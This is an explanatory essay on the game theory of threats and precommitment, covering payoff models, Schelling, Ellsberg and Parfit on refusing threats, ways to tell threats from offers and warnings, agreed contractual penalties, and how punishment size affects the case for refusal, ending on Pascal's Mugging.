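# Precommitting to refuse deals backed by extreme punishment, and the limits of doing so

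## Threats, punishments and the argument for refusing in advance

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless he meets a demand, made in order to get him to comply. Blackmail and nuclear ultimatums are examples. Someone who expects a refusal has little reason to threaten, so an old piece of strategic advice is to announce beforehand that you refuse such deals and to take steps that will hold you to it. Economists and philosophers call such a step a precommitment because it fixes, or at least strongly constrains, what one will do later. However, anyone who follows this advice may one day suffer a punishment, possibly a very severe one, that he could have avoided by meeting a small demand.

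### One threat and its payoffs

Suppose one agent, the threatener, demands something of another, the target, and announces that he will punish a refusal. If the target gives in, it loses 10 and the threatener gains 20. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the punishment, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1, because punishing is some trouble to him. If he never makes the threat, both get 0.

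| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; the target gives in | −10 | +20 |
| Threat; the target refuses; punishment follows | −100 | −1 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another and need not be sums of money. Each agent has its own scale, so the threatener can gain 20 from something by which the target loses 10. Zero is the baseline, meaning what would have happened if no proposal had been possible, and every other number is a gain or loss relative to it.

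Often the target will be unsure whether the threatener would carry out the punishment. It can then compare its options by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the punishment would mean a loss of 100, giving in would mean a loss of 10, and refusing without being punished would mean no loss. If the target puts the chance of punishment at one half, refusing has an expected loss of 50, so giving in is better. At a chance of one in twenty, the expected loss from refusing falls to 5, so refusing is better. A punishment is extreme when it is so much larger than the loss from meeting the demand that even a small chance of it can outweigh that loss. If the punishment were 1,000,000 instead of 100, a chance of one in ten thousand would already make the expected loss from refusing ten times the loss from giving in.

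Game theorists use backward induction to predict what the two agents will do. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* describes the method: a player works out what should happen at the last stage of the game, then reasons back stage by stage to the first.

Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 1 by punishing it and could no longer gain anything, so if he chose afresh he would not punish. A target that could count on this would always refuse, and the threat would be empty. Threats work because threateners find ways around this problem. Suppose this one has arranged things so that he will punish any refusal of a threat he has made, and the target has good reason to believe it. The threat is then credible, and the last open decision is the target's. It gives in, because it would lose 10 by giving in and 100 by refusing. One stage earlier, the threatener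 can gain 20 by threatening or get 0 by leaving the target alone, so he threatens, and the target ends at −10.

If the target has made certain before any threat that it will refuse, and the threatener knows this, he expects −1 from threatening and 0 from staying away, so he stays away. The target ends at 0, which is 10 better than before, because it could no longer give in, as it otherwise would have. It never suffers the punishment it was prepared to accept.

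The payoffs are the same whether the target is choosing an act or a policy, meaning a standing rule for every proposal of a certain kind. When it chooses an act, the threat has already been made, and giving in beats refusing by 90. When it chooses a policy, the threatener has not yet decided whether to make the threat and will take the policy into account. A policy of refusing therefore yields 0, while a policy of giving in yields −10. The two rankings are compatible because the policy affects the threatener's expectations, which the act comes too late to do. But if a threat arrives despite a policy of refusing, the target can't act on both rankings. Following the policy then leaves it 90 worse off than giving in would, and it gets nothing in return if no one else is watching.

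Other people often see how a target responds to a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, points out that giving in encourages others to try the same thing, so yielding to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000. In such cases, the 10 in the table is too low, and refusing may be the better act as well as the better policy. But the argument for refusing in advance does not depend on reputation, and it applies even to a target that will meet only one threatener, once.

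### Schelling and Ellsberg

The classic statement of the underlying idea is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956): "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school from reading reviews of the book that founded game theory, rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it confirmed.

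Schelling wrote about bargaining in general and used everyday examples. Suppose a man would pay up to $20,000 for a house. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and can prove this to the seller, the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. In such bargaining, qualities usually seen as strengths can be a handicap. Schelling remarked that a caller who threatens to stab himself on the doorstep unless the householder gives him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

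Schelling saw that a threat like the one in the table has a weakness, because the threatener gains nothing by punishing, either before or after the target acts. He may still have an incentive to commit himself to punishing, since the threat itself gets him what he wants, and if it succeeds he never has to carry it out. As Schelling wrote, "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment." For the same reason, he denied that a threat can be too large to deter, unless its size makes it hard to believe. The reasoning about certainty also applies to the target's refusal. The more certain the threatener is that the target will refuse, the less often the target will have to do so.

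Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, covered much of the same ground, largely independently. On 10 March 1959 he gave a public lecture in Boston on what he called the art of coercion, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with Air Force funding, reprinted it nine years later as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). The paper treats blackmail and deterrence as one activity, influencing another's choice by threats, and reduces it to a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes.

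Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* retells one of Ellsberg's cases, which came from a newspaper. In December 1958 a woman demanded money from a bank teller in New York. She claimed in a note that she had a glass of acid and that two men were with her in the bank. The teller saw a glass of colourless liquid on his ledge and handed over $3,420. He decided what to do only when the threat was in front of him. According to Casselman, he had to estimate how much damage he would suffer if he refused and how likely the woman was to carry out her threat. Ellsberg showed that there is a critical probability of punishment above which a victim in this position should comply.

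The blackmailer needs to raise the victim's estimate above that figure. This is difficult because threats have a "built-in implausibility", in the words of the lecture's published abstract, since carrying them out would hurt the blackmailer or be irrational. Ellsberg listed four main techniques. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, or put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down. He can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. Or he can appear irrational, which is easiest if he really is irrational, and Ellsberg gave Hitler as an example.

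Ellsberg's list is for people making threats, but Schelling had already observed in the 1956 essay that similar techniques may be open to the person threatened. If the threat is meant to stop him from doing something, his best defence is to do it before the threat comes. Failing that, he can commit himself to doing it. He can share the risk with others beforehand, so that the punishment would hardly affect him. He can make himself unreachable, since a threat works only if he receives it. Or he can seem too obstinate to heed a threat or too dull to understand one. Schelling thought genuine obstinacy or ignorance might work best of all because it is more convincing, though if it fails to convince and the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose. All of these defences depend on timing. The target has to show his obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, and "it does no good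 to be incredulous, or out of town" when the message arrives.

### Parfit's robbery

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, turned this thought into a story he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The man orders the owner to open the safe that holds the owner's gold, and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes.

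If the owner hands over the gold, the robber still has a strong reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner ignores the threat, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he is serious about the others. Instead, before the robber can stop him, the owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. Nothing the robber can do will now get the safe open, so he can only flee. He also has less reason to kill anyone first, because a man in this state is unlikely to write down the number of his car.

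Parfit thought that on any plausible theory of rationality, the owner acts rationally in taking the drug, though what he does under its influence is irrational. So it can be rational to make oneself into someone who will act irrationally, which Parfit called "rational irrationality".

The robbery differs from the table in that the owner takes the drug after the threat, which by Schelling's rule is too late. The drug still works because the robber has not bound himself to shoot. He would shoot only to get the gold or to protect himself, and the drug removes the first motive and weakens the second. If the robber had already made certain that he would punish any refusal, the owner would have had to be visibly mad before the break-in.

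Parfit called this kind of threatener, the kind in the running example, a "threat-fulfiller". He always carries out his threats, even at a cost to himself, but makes them only when he expects to gain by doing so. Parfit wrote that, among people who cannot deceive one another, the answer to him is to become a "threat-ignorer", someone who ignores threats even when he knows that he will be worse off for it. The threat-fulfiller can see that his threat would fail and that he would then have to carry it out at his own expense, so he does not make it.

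Parfit also illustrated this with a story. You and I share a desert island, and you, a threat-fulfiller, have a bomb that could blow it up. You make me work for you by threatening to set it off. I turn myself into a threat-ignorer, you can see that I have done so, and my slavery ends. One day you briefly forget that I ignore threats, and you repeat yours to get a coconut I have just picked. I refuse, and you blow us both up. Parfit thought it was rational for me to become a threat-ignorer, because I was nearly certain to gain a great deal and the risk was small. But he thought it was irrational to refuse you the coconut, since I knew that refusing would be disastrous for me and better for no one. His two verdicts match the table's two rankings, one for policies and one for acts.

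### The six premises

The argument for refusing in advance takes the target's point of view, at a time before anyone has threatened it. It has six premises.

1. **The target can tell threats from other deals.** It has to recognise the proposals it means to refuse, and go on accepting ordinary trades.

2. **The threatener threatens only because he expects it to pay.** In the example he is after the 20. If he foresees −1 instead, he leaves the target alone.

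3. **The target will in fact refuse.** This concerns what it does when a threat has actually come and giving in would cost 10 against 100, whatever it resolved or announced earlier.

4. **The threatener knows this in time.** He has to know it before he makes the threat. On Parfit's island he had known it and forgot.

5. **He has not bound himself to threaten regardless.** The threatener of the example has bound himself to punish any refusal once he has made a threat, but he is still free not to make one. Had he given up that freedom too, the target's policy could no longer keep him away.

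6. **The harm suffered when refusal fails to deter is smaller than the harm of conceding.** In the single case 100 is plainly more than 10, so the comparison has to be between expected harms, with each outcome weighted by how often it would come about. Suppose that a target known to concede receives a threat on every occasion. It loses 10 each time. If a target known to refuse still receives one on one occasion in a hundred, and the threatener carries it out, its expected loss per occasion is 1.

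The conclusion is that the target does better to commit now to refusing every threat than to decide when one arrives. If the first five premises always hold, nobody makes a threat and the target keeps its payoff of 0. The sixth premise covers cases where one of those five fails.

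## Which deals count as threats

An agent that intends to refuse threats but still trade has to distinguish threats from offers, and it can't do so by their form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* breaks either kind of proposal into two conditional statements. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. A travel agent will give a customer a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she doesn't. Both proposals attach a better consequence to compliance than to refusal. Even the words "your money or your life" are an offer if they come from a company selling a life-saving drug.

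The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline of what normally happens. A robber's proposal is a threat because people who keep their valuables normally walk home unharmed, so the harm he proposes is worse than the baseline. A travel agent makes an offer, since people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one. A warning also announces something unpleasant, but it would have happened without the announcement.

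Some proposals are part threat and part offer. Suppose a developer offers a shopkeeper a good price for his shop and says he will burn it down if the shopkeeper won't sell. The fire would leave the shopkeeper below the baseline, so this is a threat, and a policy of refusing threats has to reject the whole proposal, including the good price. An argument about changes to contracts in Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge's *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016) suggests that this policy doesn't lose good sales. If the shop is worth £20,000 more to the developer than to the shopkeeper, some price between their valuations will secure the sale without the threat. If it is worth more to the shopkeeper, no price suits both, and the threat can only force a sale that leaves them jointly worse off.

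### What to measure against

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay *Coercion* set the terms of the modern debate, took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required, and Nozick saw that the two can differ. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat one another. Nozick resolved the conflict by using the baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

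The philosopher Alan Wertheimer later defined threats without the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, applies the idea to a caterer who, an hour before the guests arrive, raises his price by half. The caterer is selling the hostess something she already owns, a party at the original price.

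A moral baseline is well suited to assigning blame but less suited to deciding what to refuse. In criticising Nozick, Elhauge argues that adding morality to the prediction makes a difference only where the proposer would have done the wrongful thing anyway, and that blocking the deal in those cases guarantees the wrong. For example, if the owner would have beaten the slave that day whatever anyone said, a slave who refuses on principle will still be beaten.

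Elhauge therefore asks a purely factual question, which is whether the proposer would have taken the threatened action if he could not have made the threat. The threat is "contrived" if he would not have, and an uncontrived warning if he would. The test uses nearly the same baseline as the table of payoffs above.

Nobody can observe what a party would have done without the power to threaten, but we can often infer it from the party's preferences. In the US Affordable Care Act, Congress threatened to take existing funds for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, from any state that refused to expand it. Elhauge argues that Congress preferred an expanded Medicaid to the existing one, and the existing one to none. Without the power to threaten, Congress would have kept paying for the existing programme, and it did not try to abolish the programme after the Supreme Court struck down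 the threat in 2012. The threat was therefore contrived. The Court did let Congress withhold the new money from states that refused, which was not a contrived threat because Congress would never have paid that money without the expansion.

A contrived threat can be credible. The threatener in the running example has arranged to punish any refusal, so the target is right to believe him, but he would not have made the arrangement if he had been unable to make threats. Elhauge departs here from Schelling, who called a statement a warning if the speaker, just before making it, already had reason to do what he announced. By Schelling's definition, a threatener can turn his threat into a warning by committing himself to the punishment before he announces it.

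Katz illustrates the difference with a story about two actresses, Mildred and Abigail, who are competing for the same part. Mildred posts a letter to Abigail's husband about Abigail's affairs, then telephones Abigail to say it will arrive during the audition. Abigail stays at home to intercept it. When Mildred calls, the letter is already on its way whatever either of them does, so the call looks like a warning. But Mildred posted the letter only because she could then make the call. If she had known that Abigail would go to the audition regardless, she would have had nothing to gain by posting it. A policy of refusing threats should cover this call, but under Schelling's definition it would not.

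A speaker's motive can also mislead people about whether a statement is a threat. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's 1969 essay, lists a disputed case in which an employer would rather close than run a unionised firm, and truthfully says so to sway the vote. By Elhauge's test this is a warning, because the firm would close after a union victory even if the employer had said nothing. If the workers treat it as a threat and vote the union in, they lose their jobs.

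### Attempts at a formal definition

Contributors to the web forum LessWrong tried to define the distinction for use in decision theory. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) asked why the baseline should matter, since nobody can undo a proposal once it has arrived, and the remaining payoffs may be the same for a threat as for a trade. He suspected that people call a situation "blackmail" after somehow working out that they shouldn't cooperate. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" relies on intuition to decide which deals to refuse.

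Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, asked for test cases and gave one. A has contracted to make B a car for £100, with no colour specified. Black paint costs £1. Green paint, which B dislikes, costs £150. A commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless B pays another £10. One commenter argued that this is blackmail because A would have no motive to use green paint if B were a rock. Another objected that one could imagine a rock that automatically answers "please don't, I'll offer £10". The test therefore requires settling the baseline before deciding what counts as a rock.

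The thread also describes a baron who holds letters that would disgrace a countess. A newspaper has offered him $100,000 for them, and he offers them to her for $50,000. Most people would call that blackmail, but he will sell to the newspaper if she refuses. A baronet also has letters that would disgrace her, but he would have to pay to get them published. The countess does well to commit to refusing the baronet while staying open to the baron's offer.

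This partly answers Nesov. The countess can face the same payoffs in both cases, but if the men expect her to refuse, the baronet stays away while the baron goes to the newspaper. Refusing in advance deters only people like the baronet, so the argument for it has to use as its baseline what the proposer would have done if no proposal had been possible, whatever one thinks of his morals.

Under that baseline, a deal can also count as a threat when it contains nothing resembling a harm. *Game Manipulators* (2023) analyses binding contracts in which an outsider demands a fee from a player and, if she declines, pays her a bonus whenever she makes a certain move. Suppose she earns 4 because her rival expects her to choose Bottom, which is always 1 better for her than Top. A bonus of 2 for playing Top makes Top the better choice. The rival foresees this and changes his own move, leaving her with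 2, including the bonus. She would therefore pay up to 2 to avoid being offered the bonus. No one has violated her rights, but she is worse off than if the outsider had been unable to propose anything, and he has paid money he would otherwise have kept.

### Four hard cases

Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* instead distinguishes trade, extortion and retaliation. In trade, both sides change what they do and both end up better off than the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it hands something over. Retaliation also does harm, usually to both sides, but in response to an uncooperative or harmful act. Baumann admits that the default is vague and suggests it could mean what an agent would do if it simply maximised its own utility.

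Applying these approaches to the same four cases shows how they differ. In the first, a landlord gives a tenant who owes £3,000 two weeks to pay or leave. In the second, a state announces that it will imprison thieves. In the third, a boss has decided to dismiss a worker who has a year left on his contract and costs the firm more than he brings in, but will keep him on if he accepts lower pay. In the fourth, a seller would accept £100 for a painting that is worth £200 to the buyer, but binds himself never to take less than £190, which gives him 90% of the gain.

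| Proposal | Against what normally happens | Against what ought to happen | Against no proposal being possible | By Baumann's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rent or leave | Not a threat | Not a threat, if he has the right to evict | Warning if he would evict anyway, otherwise threat | Retaliation |
| Steal and go to prison | Not a threat | Not a threat | Mostly a threat | Retaliation |
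| Take less pay or lose the job | Threat | Threat, because of the contract | Warning | Trade |
| Pay £190 or go without | Depends on the usual price | Offer, unless he owes her a fair price | Offer | Trade |

The boss's proposal is the clearest case. Workers with a year left on their contracts normally keep their jobs, and this worker has a right to keep his. If he refuses every proposal that either of those standards counts as a threat, he will be out of work when he could have stayed on for less money. A reputation for refusing would not have helped him, since the boss decided to dismiss him before thinking of the pay cut. He is free to accept under the no-proposal baseline, but he should still consider the size of the cut. Elhauge observes that a demand can be partly contrived. If the boss would have kept him for 5% less but asks for 20%, the threat to dismiss him over the remaining 15%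 is contrived.

The no-proposal baseline works less well for the landlord. If another tenant is waiting, he would evict anyway, so the notice is a warning. But if the flat would otherwise stand empty, he may prefer a tenant who pays late to no tenant. He would then evict only to get his money, and a tenant with a policy of refusing contrived threats would try to keep both the flat and the £3,000. This might work once, but an agent with that policy would default on every debt that costs more to collect than it is worth, and no one who knew of the policy would rent it a flat. The mistake is to set the baseline on the day of the notice, because the tenant accepted the risk of eviction when he signed the lease, and without the lease he would have had no flat.

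Criminal law, unlike a contract, applies to people who never agreed to it. Prisons are expensive, and a state that could not announce its penalties would have much less reason to impose them, though it might still lock up some offenders to keep them off the streets. Most criminal penalties are therefore threats by the no-proposal baseline. Elhauge avoids this problem by excluding cases in which the government may compel people directly. Baumann's category of retaliation covers punishment for theft, but not laws that punish people for failing to help a stranger in an emergency. These laws technically fit Baumann's definition of extortion, and Baumann suggests that people accept them because the average person gains from them. A would-be thief has a simpler reason to leave criminal penalties out of a refusal policy. The state sets one penalty for millions of people and won't repeal it just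 because one of them is known to be stubborn.

Elhauge's test fails in the seller's case, as Elhauge concedes it does for any bargain over a surplus that neither side can get elsewhere. If the seller could not insist on £190, he would take £101. But if the buyer could not insist on a low price, she would pay £199, so every price between £101 and £199 rests on a contrived threat by each side. If neither side could make any proposal, there would be no sale, and buying at £190 leaves the buyer £10 better off than that. A policy of refusing only threats therefore lets her accept, which gives sellers who know about the policy good reason to bind themselves to £190. A definition of threats can't settle how to divide the surplus fairly.

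### What a misclassification costs

Proposers know which label suits them, so the target will sometimes misjudge whether a deal is a threat. Elhauge thinks this is why contract law requires an objective reason for a threatened breach. Someone who says he is angry enough to break a contract at his own expense may be telling the truth, but anger is easy to fake, and people can also work themselves into it because it makes their threats more believable.

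The payoffs from the running example show how accurately the target has to tell threats from warnings. Suppose it refuses everything it takes for a threat, and proposers know this. It gains 10 for each real threat this deters. It loses 90 for each warning it mistakes for a threat, because it suffers the 100 when it could have lost only 10. If every proposal it would refuse is either a real threat or a mistaken warning, the policy leaves the target better off only if fewer than one in ten of them are warnings. When the punishment is 1,000,000, the limit falls to one in 100,000.

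The reverse error usually does less harm in a single case, since giving in loses 10, but it encourages threateners to disguise their threats. Elhauge finds a compromise in the law of duress, where courts generally step in only if the threatened action would have left the victim significantly worse off. Below that level, the harm courts might prevent doesn't justify the cost of litigation and the risk of striking down an honest warning.

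### Punishments agreed in advance

Refusing every deal that involves an extreme punishment would rule out some deals that help the agent, though it would be simpler than using baselines. In one of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he promises the only other driver a reward if she takes him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and he can't deceive anyone. Both can see that he will have nothing to gain by paying once he is home, so she leaves him there.

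Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 to a stranded man and the reward would cost him 10. The driver offers him a bomb to strap on, which will go off unless he pays by the next evening. He should be delighted, and would ask for the bomb if she didn't suggest it. He will certainly pay if he is wearing it, and she can see that, so she rescues him and he ends up with 990 instead of 0. The punishment for not paying is dreadful, but the proposal is not a threat, because he can refuse it and be exactly where he was.

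A bomb is far more than he needs. If the driver always finds out when he fails to pay, any penalty above 10 is enough, and a smaller one is safer because shut banks could stop him from paying. If the penalty were 1,000,000, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing by accident would cancel the benefit of the rescue. Extreme penalties become useful when breaches are hard to detect. If only one failure in 10,000 were detected, the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 to make paying worthwhile.

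The economist James Mirrlees took this reasoning to its limit in the 1970s. He considered an employer who sees what a worker produces but not how hard he tries, when output also depends on luck. Paying by results exposes the worker to risk, which he dislikes and has to be compensated for. Mirrlees showed that under certain conditions the employer can do almost as well as if he saw the worker's effort, by paying a fixed wage and imposing a terrible penalty if output falls below some extremely low level.

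Suppose luck follows the normal bell curve, and measure output in standard deviations of luck. Let F be the probability that a worker who makes the agreed effort still falls below the cut-off, and let f be the rate at which that probability rises as he reduces his effort. If a little less effort saves him c per unit, the smallest penalty K that keeps him working satisfies K × f = c. His expected loss when he makes the agreed effort is then K × F, or c × F/f. On the bell curve, F shrinks faster than f as the cut-off moves down, so this loss shrinks too. If c is 1, a cut-off two standard deviations below the expected output requires a penalty of about 19, with an expected loss of 0.42. At four standard deviations, the penalty is about 7,500 and the expected loss is 0.24. As the cut-off falls further, the penalty grows without limit and the expected loss approaches zero.

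The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It requires that there be no limit to how much the worker can lose, which is false of anyone who can go bankrupt. It also fails if the chance of very bad luck falls off only exponentially, because F/f then stays constant and making the penalty rarer and harsher gains nothing. Since the contract makes everyone work, the few people it punishes have all done what they promised.

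Mirrlees's worker is never supposed to break the agreement, but in many contracts both sides would like to leave room for it. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies agreements in which either party may later receive a better outside offer and can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed at the start. Suppose a builder and a customer each expect to gain 10 from a job, and the builder has a one-in-four chance of being offered other work worth 50 to him. If the contract is unbreakable, both get 10. If he can leave by paying 15, he takes the other work when it comes and keeps 35, while the customer receives 15 instead of 10. On average, the builder now gets 16.25 and the customer 11.25. With an exit penalty of 1,000, he would never leave, and both would again get 10.

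When either party can leave a contract by paying a penalty, each may stay when it should leave, hoping that the other will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser proved that such contracts can still raise both parties' expected payoffs, and can make possible some deals that neither would accept without a way out.

English and American courts are wary of large penalties even when both parties have agreed to them. They will generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if its purpose is to frighten the other side into performing. Since 2015 the English test has been whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in performance. One justification is that contract law exists to compensate people, not punish them. Another is that a heavy penalty can keep someone on the wrong job, as in the builder's case. A large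 penalty also gives the party who would collect it a reason to provoke a breach, and people signing contracts tend to underestimate their own chance of breaching them.

The judge Richard Posner applied the rule against penalties in a 1985 American case, *Lake River v. Carborundum*, but doubted that it made sense between experienced businesses. He pointed out that agreeing to a penalty makes a promise believable, and that some worthwhile contracts might not be made without one. The traveller is in the same position, because although an ordinary court could rescue him by enforcing his promise to pay 10, a rule against penalties leaves him in the desert if no court can reach him.

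A ban on all extreme punishment would therefore cost the traveller 990, and it would rule out deals between strangers when cheating is so hard to detect that only a severe penalty would deter it. It would also protect people from accidents and from penalties they had not thought through, and those risks are a good reason to keep agreed penalties as small as will work. A ban on threats allows all of these deals, provided that the agent applies it to the whole agreement and not just to the penalty clause. The agent also has to consider how the agreement came about. If a robber makes his victim sign a contract at gunpoint, with a bomb to enforce it, the contract is still a threat, because she could not have declined and been left as she was.

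## How the size of the punishment changes the case for refusing

Premise 6 of the argument for refusing in advance was that the harm suffered when refusal fails to deter is smaller than the harm of conceding. Whether this is true depends largely on how severe the punishment is. In this version of the running example, the target still loses 10 by conceding, but it loses a variable amount, L, if it is punished.

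Once a threat has arrived, the target has to estimate the probability p that the threatener will carry it out. If giving in loses 10 and the punishment is a loss of L, refusing has an expected loss of p × L, so it is better than giving in only if p is below 10/L. That threshold is 10% for a punishment of 100 and 0.1% for a punishment of 10,000.

Ellsberg calls this limit the critical probability in his account of blackmail, and later writers on nuclear crises call it the critical risk. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* grounds the idea more firmly in a model where the two sides lack full information about each other.

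The bank teller of December 1958 had a critical risk close to zero. The economist Tim Harford points out in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) that the money wasn't the teller's, so he lost very little by handing it over. He could have reasoned that the woman would gain nothing by throwing acid at him except a longer prison sentence. But even if he had been almost sure she was bluffing, paying would have been the sensible choice. She was carrying a glass of tap water when she was caught at a second robbery. Another robber of the period got $5,000 by brandishing what looked like a grenade, though a real one would have killed him too.

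If a threatener makes the punishment 100 times worse, the threat can be 100 times less believable and still carry the same expected punishment. Schelling held that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Measured by expected punishment, a larger threat is more effective as long as its probability falls by a smaller factor than its size grows.

### Refusal as a policy

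Before any threat arrives, the target is choosing between a policy of conceding and a policy of refusing. Suppose a target known to concede is threatened on half of all occasions and loses 10 each time, an average of 5 per occasion. A target known to refuse loses nothing unless someone threatens it anyway and carries out the punishment, which has probability q on any one occasion and causes a loss of L. The refusal policy is better only if q × L is less than 5.

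| Punishment (L) | Refuse a threat that has arrived if the chance of execution is below | Adopt a refusal policy if the chance of an executed threat, per occasion, is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0005% |

The last column shows how well refusal has to deter threats. If the threatener punishes every refusal and L is 100, the policy has to reduce threats from one occasion in two to fewer than one in 20. If L is 10,000, it has to reduce them to fewer than one in 2,000. The requirement is weaker if the threatener often backs down. If he carries out only a tenth of his threats and L is 10,000, fewer than one in 200 is enough.

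Rates this low are hard to estimate from experience. It would take about 60 occasions in a row without a threat being carried out to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is under 5%, and about 6,000 to show that it is under 0.05%. Few people or governments face extreme threats that often, so most have to work out from the threatener's motives whether refusal will deter him.

### What the threatener has to believe

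The threatener gains 20 if the target gives in and loses 1 if he has to punish it. If he expects it to give in with probability x, his expected gain from threatening is 20x − (1 − x), which is positive when x is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. To deter him, the target has to make him more than 95% confident that it will refuse. It could even concede with a fixed probability below 1/21 and still deter him. If he lost 20 instead of 1 by punishing, he would threaten only if he expected the target to give in more than half the time, so the target could deter him by making him think refusal was slightly more likely than not.

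These figures hold only if he always carries out his threats. If he followed through only half the time, he would lose 0.5 on average from a refusal, and he would need just a 1 in 41 chance that the target would give in. A pure bluffer risks nothing, so even a very well-established policy of refusal may not stop him from trying, though he won't punish a target that refuses.

The target's loss from the punishment, L, does not appear in the threatener's calculation. If a worse punishment is no harder to carry out, the threatener is as hard to deter when the punishment is 10,000 as when it is 100, but the target loses 100 times as much if deterrence fails. Deterrence is also worth more to the target when the punishment is larger, because the threatener can demand more. If there is a 10% chance that the threat will be carried out, the target would give up as much as 10 to avoid a punishment of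 100, and as much as 1,000 to avoid one of 10,000.

If the threatener raises his demand to 1,000, the critical risk returns to 10%, and refusing is as reasonable as it was when he demanded 10 and threatened 100. Refusal is hardest to justify when an enormous punishment backs a very small demand.

### Three conditions for extortion

In a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann combines both sides' calculations and proposes that extortion works well only if three ratios all favour the threatener.

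| Ratio | Favours the threatener if | Running example | If punishing costs him 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁: his gain if the target gives in, divided by his loss if he punishes | above 1 | 20 | 1 |
| r₂: the target's loss from giving in, divided by its further loss if it refuses and he punishes | below 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| t: the target's loss from the punishment, divided by his own | above 1 | 100 | 5 |

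Two of these ratios determine the break-even points. To come out ahead, the threatener needs the target to give in with a probability above 1/(1 + r₁), and the target's critical risk is r₂/(1 + r₂). When either ratio is 1, the corresponding probability is one half. Baumann's cut-offs are therefore rules of thumb. A threat can still be worth making when r₁ is below 1 if the threatener is confident enough that the target will give in.

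The ratio t is less reliable because it divides one agent's utility by another's. Each utility has its own scale, so changing one agent's units changes t. The ratio makes sense if both agents value money equally, as in Baumann's example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to destroy all of Bob's money. She demands $1,000. Here r₁ is 2, r₂ is 1/9 and t is 20, so the threat is workable. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would be 9, and Bob would have little reason to pay.

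Bob can improve his position by arranging to retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives him his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500, and r₁ falls to 0.4. She now needs to be 71% sure that he will pay, up from 33%. But Bob loses another $1,000 if she presses her button anyway. He could also keep his wealth in a form that is useless to her. If he had a doctorate instead of money, she could threaten to annul it, but he would have nothing to give her.

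Baumann leaves open how large a punishment a threatener would choose if he could. A larger one lowers r₂, which helps him, but he usually also loses more by carrying it out, which lowers r₁. Suppose that in the running example the threatener always loses 1% of what the target loses from the punishment. If the punishment takes 10,000 from the target, he loses 100, and he will threaten only if he expects the target to give in more than 83% of the time. The target can deter him by making him a little over 17% confident that it will refuse. Extreme punishments are therefore hardest to deter when the threatener loses almost nothing by carrying them out.

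### Punishments without limit

A threatener who only has to talk can name any punishment he likes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, described such a case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

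Almost everyone would assume the stranger is lying. But the critical risk is now the value of five dollars divided by the badness of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths, and it is hard to justify a probability that low. Yudkowsky considered a formal version of Occam's razor in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. The stranger's story takes many bits to describe, so it starts out very improbable. However, adding another arrow to his number takes only a few more bits and makes the threat vastly larger, so the threat grows much faster than its probability shrinks.

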